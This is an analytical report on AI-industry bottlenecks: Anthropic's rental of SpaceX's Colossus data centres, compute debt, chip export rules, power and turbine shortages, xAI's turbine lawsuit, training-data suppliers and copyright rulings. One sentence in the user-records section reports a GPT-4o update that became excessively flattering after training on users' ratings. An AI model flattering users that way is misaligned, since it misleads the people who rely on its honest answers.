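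### Renting Colossus 1 from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's Memphis data centres, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX sells a competing model, Grok, and Musk has publicly criticised Claude, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what SpaceXAI had been using at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic had.

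By June the deal also covered part of a newer site, Colossus 2. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 chips, or around $3,800 per chip per month, a little over $5 an hour. Bloomberg put the total at nearly $45 billion (*Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic was paying a large premium. The rent of $15 billion a year was almost as much as OpenAI reportedly spent on all its cloud computing in 2025.

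Despite the 2029 end date, either company could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models.

By October the deal had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. The notice period is still 90 days, but neither side can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. Anthropic therefore could not lose any of the capacity this way until about April 2027.

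SpaceX would also lose revenue if it evicted Anthropic and could not quickly find another tenant. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, brought in 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, about $5.0 billion. When the deal was smaller, PitchBook (2026), a financial research firm, estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 to $5 billion, which is less than two months' rent at the new rate. Failing to find enough chips elsewhere would hurt Anthropic far more than the cost of moving.

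So far SpaceX has used its position to earn money and keep its options open, and has not withheld compute from a competitor. The compute shortage explains much of this. While compute is scarce, only SpaceX can credibly threaten to leave. If compute became plentiful, Anthropic could use the same clause to leave an expensive contract, and SpaceX would be left with empty data centres. Cape Fear Advisors expect SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops, because Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

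### Borrowing to build

The replacement capacity depends on heavy investment. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026, including about $670 billion from the largest American technology companies. Capital spending now takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, according to Epoch AI, so further growth will have to rely more on borrowing.

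The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said this made trouble in one place more likely to spread.

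Some of the complexity comes from developers' short credit histories. Lenders may not want to take a risk on a company as young as Anthropic, so an older company backs the debt with its own credit. Forkast describes an arrangement in which a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys Google TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. The main bonds carry the credit rating of Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips. Broadcom takes on some of the risk that Anthropic won't pay, but the deal also helps sell its products. In another arrangement, involving a seven-month-old startup called Volta, J.P. Morgan provides a $1.3 billion letter of credit.

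Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations have kept growing. By 10 November they had reached $900.9 billion and ran to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion was due in the year after the end of September, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

Anthropic's customers have committed to much less spending than the company has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use. Many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, and it has been offering discounts to customers who commit to several years of minimum spending.

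A fall in demand wouldn't bankrupt the company at once. Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand. Even with no revenue, that would cover nearly two years of compute payments at the coming year's rate. But the company would also have to pay its staff and other bills, and the compute payments are due to rise steeply.

About $213.8 billion of the commitments may also never fall due, because it either depends on conditions, such as a supplier securing finance, a building or a permit, or falls under contracts that can end early. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda can't secure the lease on its building. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money. Under these conditions, Anthropic doesn't have to pay for machines that never arrive, but it would still be without the computing capacity it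 had planned for.

Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of the conditional $213.8 billion before October 2027, so most of that capacity will probably arrive after then. From January, SpaceX can give notice on the rental of its data centres. If lenders pull back, the new sites will be delayed further, and SpaceX's working data centres will become more valuable.

Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. He rents out data centre capacity and also has a rocket business, so he would gain if that were true. But Anthropic's amended filing contains a similar warning that its suppliers depend on outside finance, and that without it their capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

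### Chinese companies and rented chips

Governments can also intervene in these rentals. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, and American export rules apply to Nvidia chips abroad. But the rules long focused on where the chips went, so a Chinese developer that could not import an advanced Nvidia chip could rent one in a data centre in another country.

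The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. It restricts exports to particular countries and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, also requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data-centre owners that want more Nvidia chips therefore have a strong reason to turn away Chinese tenants, even in countries that have no dispute with China.

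The rule will be hard to enforce without knowing who the tenants are, because a Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or an intermediary. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like banks' "know your customer" checks, both to enforce its existing policies and to learn how companies get around them. Without such checks, nobody outside the industry can say how much computing power Chinese developers rent abroad, or how much they stand to lose.

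Chinese developers that lose access to foreign data centres will have to rely more on domestic ones, which are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. Its capacity is about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than half of what Colossus 1 has now. On Epoch AI's list of record-holding data centres, a Google site had already reached 80,000 in August 2024.

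A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main reason Huawei can't build more AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory is likely to widen from nearly three times to nine times. Together these figures imply that Huawei would produce only about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

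Huawei's chips also use more power for the same work. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt that goes to its computing equipment, while the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025 got about 900 from each megawatt of total capacity. A Chinese company would need roughly twice as much electricity to match OpenAI's compute with chips like these.

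## Electricity for data centres

Companies usually give the size of a data centre in gigawatts, while forecasts of electricity demand tend to be in terawatt-hours. A gigawatt is a unit of power, the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment. A terawatt-hour is a unit of energy, the total that a site uses over a period. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses

1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 terawatt-hours

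A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 4,200 terawatt-hours that the United States uses annually, so the country could easily supply it. But the developer needs the full gigawatt at one site from the day the chips arrive, including on the hottest evening of the summer. Spare electricity at night doesn't meet that evening demand, and spare electricity in another state helps only if power lines can carry it to the site when it is needed. A developer with chips but no grid connection has to leave them idle or build elsewhere, so access to power determines who can build.

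Forecasts of data centres' electricity use have risen. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that data centres could use 11.8 per cent of American electricity by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5 to 15.3 per cent. The laboratory's 2024 report gave a range of 6.7 to 12.0 per cent by 2028. The share is now about 4.5 per cent, according to *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026), but researchers expect data centres to account for more than 40 per cent of the growth in electricity demand over the next five years.

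EPRI, an American electricity research institute, puts the capacity of the computing equipment in American data centres at 35 to 44 gigawatts in 2024 and projects 56 to 132 gigawatts by 2030. A 4.5 per cent share of American electricity is an average draw of about 22 gigawatts, roughly half of the 2024 capacity. Much of the equipment evidently runs below full load or isn't yet in use. Utilities still have to plan for something closer to full capacity, because they can't count on every site staying half idle.

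### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, disclosed in January 2026 that the company's data-centre capacity had reached about 1.9 gigawatts, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that this powered 1.743 million H100-equivalents, so each one needed

1,900,000 kW / 1,743,000 = 1.09 kW

A gigawatt was therefore enough for about 917,000 H100-equivalents. The same division for earlier years gives much lower numbers:

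| End of year | OpenAI's power (GW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917,000 |

In two years OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold while its power grew only 9.5-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt. A developer that can't get a bigger grid connection can still add compute by replacing old chips with new ones.

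Epoch AI estimated the compute from the disclosed power, so the ratio isn't an independent measurement. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for 2025 implies a range of 0.87 to 1.52 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

### What a new site needs

A developer starts with land, preferably near a high-voltage line and a gas pipeline, and asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and may have to build new ones first. Transformers then reduce the voltage from transmission level to one the building can use. If the region has too little generation, somebody has to build a power plant. The developer also needs permits for construction, water and any generators that burn fuel. Some of these steps can overlap, so the slowest one usually determines when the data centre opens.

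New power plants have their own queue for connection to the grid. At the end of 2025 it held 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 two years earlier, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of Lawrence Berkeley figures. If past applications are a guide, most of this capacity will never be built. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13 per cent was running by the end of 2025 and 75 per cent had been withdrawn. Completed projects typically took well over three years to get a connection agreement and more than five to start operating.

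The wait is getting somewhat shorter. Plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). The queues are also shrinking, largely because applicants are withdrawing. They withdrew another 245 gigawatts in those six months. Gas capacity in the queues, however, grew from 247 to 305 gigawatts over the same period.

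Those gas plants need turbines, and GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power make most of the large ones. By July 2026 GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts and lead times of three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). It had booked 15 gigawatts of that in a single quarter. A developer that reserved a turbine in 2024 now has an advantage over later buyers, who may struggle to get one as soon even if they have more money.

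Shortages slowly attract new suppliers. All three companies are expanding production, and the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). A turbine factory pays for itself only if orders last, and Siemens Energy's executives now think high demand could continue through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). Data centres are only some of the customers, so buyers would still have to wait for turbines if AI spending fell, though not as long.

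Siemens Energy also makes transformers and plans to increase its capacity by 50 per cent by 2030. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and buyers in recent years have often waited two years or more. A data centre with its own power plant relies on fewer of the grid's transformers and lines but still needs equipment to distribute electricity on site.

### Why a cheap input can stop a project

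Electricity would make up roughly 8 per cent of the combined cost of building and powering Colossus 2, the newer of SpaceX's Memphis data centres, over five years. Epoch AI (2026) projects that the finished site will have 1.82 million H100-equivalents, draw 1.53 gigawatts for its computing equipment, and cost $58.0 billion to build, or $11.6 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. Running the equipment constantly would take 13.4 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $1.1 billion at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. Cooling would raise electricity's share a little, and staff and interest would lower it.

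Doubling the price of electricity would cost the owner about $1.1 billion more each year, whereas a one-year delay in the power connection would leave up to $58 billion of buildings and equipment earning nothing. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10 to $12 million a year per megawatt (Gaffney, *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). For a site of this size, that is $15 to $18 billion a year, roughly fifteen times the electricity bill.

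Revenue isn't profit, and the late site could still earn money once it opened, although its chips would be a year closer to obsolescence. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy include costs and timing in their financial model and still find that delay matters more than the price of electricity. They calculate that a company should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a data centre one year sooner. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost about 60 per cent as much as a year's delay, and moderate tariffs on servers would cost about a third as much.

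High energy costs sometimes stop a project. OpenAI paused one in the United Kingdom for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. But OpenAI had contracted for 10 gigawatts in the United States, three of them within 90 days, and a company with that many alternatives can be more selective about price.

### Who can say no

Many companies sell electricity in the United States, so a national concentration index for the industry would be low. But usually only one utility serves a given site, and a developer it turns away has to move or generate its own power. Utilities seldom need to refuse a developer, because offering a connection date as late as 2031 has much the same effect. Regional grid operators can also delay projects by requiring upgrades before new power plants or large customers connect. Some have set up temporary fast-track programmes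 for new generation that they consider essential to reliability.

State regulators issue air and water permits, and in many states they also decide how much of the cost of new lines and plants a utility may charge to its other customers. Cities and counties control zoning. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, supplies most of Tennessee and parts of six other states. In November 2024 its board approved 150 megawatts for the original Colossus. E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’* described the approval as the last major regulatory hurdle to that supply.

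Residents can oppose data centres by voting, campaigning and suing. On 3 November 2026 voters across the United States rejected data-centre projects and initiatives, according to Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*. Electricity bills are one reason for the opposition. Harress reports that officials at the utility Entergy have backed away from promises that other customers would not pay for the power infrastructure of a very large data-centre project in Louisiana. In Tennessee, data centres' electricity consumption grew sevenfold in five years while household bills kept rising, according to ThinkTennessee's *Powering the Boom* (2026). This doesn't prove that data centres caused the increase in bills, but voters may oppose new ones anyway. Developers plan nearly 1,340 more data centres in the Tennessee Valley Authority's territory.

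A local refusal usually moves a project instead of ending it. The developer loses time, though, and may have to start again with a new utility, new permits and different neighbours.

### xAI's turbines

xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, got around the wait for the grid by bringing its own generators. According to Cleanview, it powered up Colossus 1 in September 2024, four months after the first mobile generators arrived and two months before the TVA board's approval. By May 2025 the site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid and the company had asked for another 150.

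For Colossus 2, xAI bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis, and installed gas turbines on trailers there. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would not need air permits because they were mobile and each would stay for less than a year. By July 2026 the regulator had counted 69 turbines, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. Gaffney puts the plant's capacity at about 1,775 megawatts, close to that of the largest power plants in the state.

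People living near xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi describe a constant drone, like that of an aircraft, which a $7 million sound wall has done little to reduce. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP estimates that the plant could release about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog, and wants the court to order pollution controls.

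The Justice Department sided with the company and asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok, SpaceXAI's model, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. The court rejected the department's request on 19 October. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also denied xAI's own motion to dismiss, and the case continues. She ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court.

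The NAACP is also seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation per turbine per day, 27 turbines would cost the company about $3.4 million a day, though the court could count more. By Cleanview's estimate, 495 megawatts of computing brings in around $14 to $16 million a day, so a company might reasonably accept penalties of this size as a cost of opening early. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more damaging, and would also affect Anthropic, which rents part of Colossus 2 and has no control over how SpaceX powers it.

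State officials have been more accommodating than the federal court, though not on everything. In July, SpaceXAI agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). In November, the state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). That month, regulators also detailed penalties for starting construction without water permits. The company had told investors that these penalties could reach $6.1 million (Daily Press, 2026, *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*).

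Generating its own electricity freed xAI from the utility's timetable but made it dependent on turbine suppliers, gas deliveries, air permits and the courts. Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power* reports that SpaceXAI has also asked TVA to supply more electricity directly to Colossus 2. A third of planned American data centres would also have their own generation "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the utility's meter, and most of it would burn gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

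### The United States, the Gulf states and China

Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates highest for data-centre investment, mainly because large projects get built fastest there. Germany, with the longest waits, ranks last. The order is sensitive to delays. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If war in the Middle East delayed projects in the Emirates by a year and a half, the Emirates would fall to fourth.

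The Gulf states can offer developers energy and capital, and their governments can allocate land and electricity and approve large projects quickly. But the Gulf states don't make advanced AI chips, so they depend on foreign suppliers and on the US government's willingness to allow exports of American chips to the region.

China generates more electricity than any other country, more than twice as much as the United States, and has been adding power plants and transmission lines much faster. Yet Chinese companies owned only about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Even if each used as much power as those at Huawei's Horinger site, together they would draw about 2.1 gigawatts, only slightly more than OpenAI's data centres drew at the time.

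Chips and electricity have to be used together, in proportions that the chip's design largely fixes. If P is the power available, w the power each chip needs, and K the number of chips, the number that can run is

N = min(P/w, K)

In China, K is the smaller term, so another gigawatt of power adds no computing. In the United States, the smaller term varies by developer, because advanced chips are scarce there too. For a developer with chips it cannot yet power, another gigawatt could run about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

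Plentiful electricity helps China tolerate the heavy power use, or high w, of its domestic chips, but it can't make up for a low K in the same way. American export controls can therefore hold back Chinese AI despite China's advantage in electricity. That advantage would become much more valuable if Chinese factories learned to make advanced chips in large numbers, since Chinese developers could probably connect them to power quickly while some American competitors were still waiting for turbines.

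## Training data and the people and firms that supply it

A developer with chips and electricity still needs training data. Because data is easy to copy, holding it gives a company leverage only if its rivals can neither get a copy nor make a substitute.

### Five kinds of data

| Kind of data | What it adds to a model | Who can keep it from others |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Fluent language and general knowledge | Website owners, but only in part |
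| Licensed archives | Reliable, specialised or recent material | The publisher |
| Work by paid experts | Examples and judgements of professional work | Whoever paid for it, though others can hire similar experts |
| Records of users' interactions | Evidence of what people want and where models fail | The company that has the users |
| Model-generated data and task environments | Practice on problems with checkable answers | The maker, though others can build their own |

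Much of the data used in pretraining is public web text. Any developer can run a crawler, and the nonprofit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of pages. Website owners can make collection harder with logins, paywalls and software that detects bots. Cen and colleagues ran into all three when they collected documents for their map of the industry. These barriers don't affect copies that developers already have, so they probably hurt newcomers more than established firms.

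Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, shows how far a publisher can withhold an archive. Thomson Reuters' editors add headnotes, short summaries of the points of law, to public court judgments. A startup called Ross Intelligence wanted this material for a competing research tool. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, Thomson Reuters says it refused Ross a licence and Ross then got the content through another company, LegalEase. Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross could have built its product from the judgments it already had. If so, the archive would have saved Ross a lot of work but was not essential.

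Paid experts show a model how a professional gets from a request to a finished piece of work. In China, platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay teachers, engineers and architects 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $75) per task and keep broad rights to reuse the results, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). The American company Mercor pays up to $200 an hour. Many businesses refuse to give AI developers records of how their staff work because they fear helping to automate their own business. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* describes how AI labs get around this by hiring the businesses' former employees, whose know-how the businesses can't easily withhold.

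The newest kind of data is the task environment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The environment includes the task, a simulated workplace (such as a copy of a company's software), and a verifier, which is a program or scoring guide used to judge the result. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry, describes demand moving from simple labels to task environments. Models help make these environments and also write practice problems and worked solutions.

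### Copyright in the United States and Europe

American law allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission as "fair use". Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on using books to train AI models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training was fair use but that keeping a central library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta largely because the authors had not produced good evidence of harm to their sales. Both decisions depended on the evidence in each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), so other authors could still win.

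Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic paid roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books. The payment was for how it had obtained the books, although Mills calls the settlement a benchmark for unlicensed training. A developer that bought and scanned the same books would have been in a much stronger legal position.

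The first American appeals court to rule on AI training, the Third Circuit, sided with the rights holder in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* on 29 September 2026. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found 2,243 Westlaw headnotes original enough for copyright protection and held that using them to train a competing product was not fair use.

Commentators disagree about how broadly this ruling applies. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging, which would cover most books and news. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, a commentary from a rights holders' group, also expects trouble for AI companies. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.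 Ross's tool found existing law for its users rather than writing new text. The ruling also doesn't bind the California courts that decided *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The narrower reading seems safer for now. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, described the question as still unsettled on 5 November.

Other cases could change the legal position again. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs. In October 2026 Canadian news publishers sued the company under an American law against bypassing technical locks. If they win, a paywall or a bot detector could become a legal barrier as well as a technical one.

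Since 2019, European Union law has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for automated analysis, unless the owner has reserved the right in a form that software can read. This opt-out gives publishers more power to exclude developers than American law clearly does. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI liable for infringing copyright in song lyrics through both the training and the output of its models. It is a court of first instance, so higher courts may disagree. In the same month the High Court in London ruled that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The photo agency Getty Images had dropped its claim about the training because it couldn't show that any had taken place in Britain. A developer may therefore be able to avoid some national rules by training elsewhere.

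### Whether licensing favours large developers

There is little direct evidence that copyright costs weigh more heavily on small AI developers than on large ones, but the arithmetic suggests that they do. The cost of a licence or settlement depends mostly on how many works a developer copies, and it doesn't fall if the developer has few customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1.5 billion, the amount of its settlement with authors, about every eight days. A year earlier, that was more than its revenue for the whole quarter. Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the copyright lawsuit against it, five years before it lost the appeal.

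Some factors make copyright less of a burden for small companies than for large ones. Publishers can charge small customers less, large developers are more attractive targets for lawsuits, and a small company can avoid much of the problem by starting from someone else's open-weight model. So copyright is mainly an obstacle to newcomers that want to train a large model from scratch. It gives no leading developer much advantage over the others, unless one of them buys exclusive rights to an archive that the others can't replace.

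### Meta buys half of Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for Meta and several of its main competitors. Meta also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. According to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes, so it had no formal power to make Scale stop serving Google or OpenAI.

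Scale's customers began leaving anyway. Fortune (2025) cited a Reuters report that Google, the largest of them, planned to cut ties and had already talked to Scale's competitors about taking over much of the work. Microsoft and xAI were also reportedly pulling back. They had more reason to worry about being watched than about being cut off, because a supplier of training data knows which skills its customers are trying to improve.

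OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence of a reaction to Meta. Its finance chief first said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale. Days later a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing the work out, but said this had begun before the purchase (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). OpenAI wanted more specialised data than Scale could provide, and Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its needs.

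Within about a month Scale cut 200 employees, 14 per cent of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 contractors, OODAloop reported. Its interim chief executive blamed excessive hiring. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reported that a year later Scale expected its business building AI applications to overtake its data business within 18 months. In December 2026 it cut dozens more jobs from the team that serves frontier developers. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, lists OpenAI and Google among that team's customers, so either they never left completely or they later gave Scale some work again.

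Competitors took up the demand. Mercor, founded in 2023, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, according to a financial document cited in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Even Meta was a customer until it paused the work after an attack on Mercor's systems in March 2026.

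The episode is limited evidence, because OpenAI was leaving Scale anyway and nobody outside these companies can tell whether changing supplier slowed the development of any model. But within days of the sale, Google could make plans to replace Scale, its main data supplier, because Scale's main asset was its ability to find skilled people and organise their work, which other companies could also do. If Meta had bought half of TSMC instead, Google would have had nowhere comparable to take its chip designs.

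Mercor's finances also suggest that suppliers have limited bargaining power. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, and its gross margin was 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with almost 90 per cent at the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Mercor predicts that its margin will reach 56 per cent by 2030, but it made that forecast while raising money. Its customers could also recruit experts directly. The technology journalist Palazzolo describes data firms as important but "not absolutely crucial", and notes that customers have cut their spending on them before.

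### American data for Chinese developers

Scale refuses to sell data to Chinese developers. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on the company's blog, Fenkell (2026) says that Scale has turned down revenue as a result and argues that other suppliers should do the same. Scale has a commercial interest in this argument because it wants American defence contracts and would benefit if its competitors had to give up Chinese customers.

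Chinese developers still buy from American data firms despite one supplier's refusal. The six largest developers spend about $500 million a year with these firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The purchases include some task environments. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China also found that American firms help supply the data for Chinese models, and recommended that Congress examine the sales.

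A ban would apply to all American suppliers, as the chip controls do, but it would probably have a smaller effect. The Australian company Appen already sells to Chinese model builders, and China has its own suppliers. Huxiu reports that one of them, UniPat, was seeking investment at a valuation of $2.5 billion when it was less than a year old. New suppliers of chips or lithography machines don't appear that quickly. Chinese developers would mainly lose access to expertise that is hard to find in China, such as experience of American offices and software.

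### How unequal data ties are

Data is the least unequal part of Cen and colleagues' network. Its Gini coefficient, on a scale from 0 (all companies equal) to 1, is 0.764, compared with 0.873 for models and 0.881 for compute and hardware. The best-connected tenth of companies have 71 per cent of the data ties.

This fits the Scale episode, but it is weak evidence of who can withhold data. The map leaves out private contracts and anything that stays inside one company, such as Google's records of its own users or the practice problems that OpenAI's models generate to train later models. A company that buys from many suppliers also scores as high as one that sells to many customers. Google and OpenAI have the most data ties to companies outside their own clusters, and the software firm Snowflake is third. No specialist supplier of training data is in the top ten.

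### What users' records are worth

A company with a popular product can see what people ask for, where they correct the model and when they give up. Nobody else can collect the same records, so usage data is the easiest of the five kinds of data to keep exclusive.

Huxiu reports offers of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of how a user went about something, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. When the founder of one profitable application company asked a friend at DeepSeek for technical advice, the friend suggested giving up the product and selling the data. Buying 10,000 of the cheaper records would cost $1.5 to $4.4 million, a trivial sum for a frontier developer. A company with few users can therefore buy some of the data it lacks, at least from application makers willing to sell.

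The records also have limits as training material. Privacy promises prevent companies from training on some of the records they hold, such as the business traffic that Anthropic has said it won't train on. Users' approval is also an unreliable measure of quality. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Developers also learn much less from each new record once they have many of the same kind, such as requests for help with an email.

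The advantage is probably largest for long tasks in real workplaces, such as a week of work on one company's software. Experts can imitate such work only slowly and expensively, while an agent that many people use produces new records of it every day. Developers don't publish comparisons of models trained with and without their users' data, so it is hard to say how much these records improve the next model.

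### Can models make their own data?

Models can generate as much text as developers want, but models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to lose rare knowledge and repeat their mistakes. The output becomes useful for training once the bad answers are filtered out, so developers are limited by compute and checking rather than by the amount of text.

Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem in a fraction q of its attempts. It needs 1/q attempts on average to produce one correct answer. Suppose also that the checker accepts every correct answer, but wrongly accepts a fraction e of the incorrect ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

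(1 − q)e / [q + (1 − q)e]

With a checker that lets through 2 per cent of wrong answers, the results are:

| Success rate q | Attempts per correct answer | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 20 | 28 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 200 | 80 per cent |

A model has the most to learn from problems it rarely solves. On those problems, each correct answer takes far more computing to produce, and a checker that was good enough for easy problems accepts mostly wrong answers.

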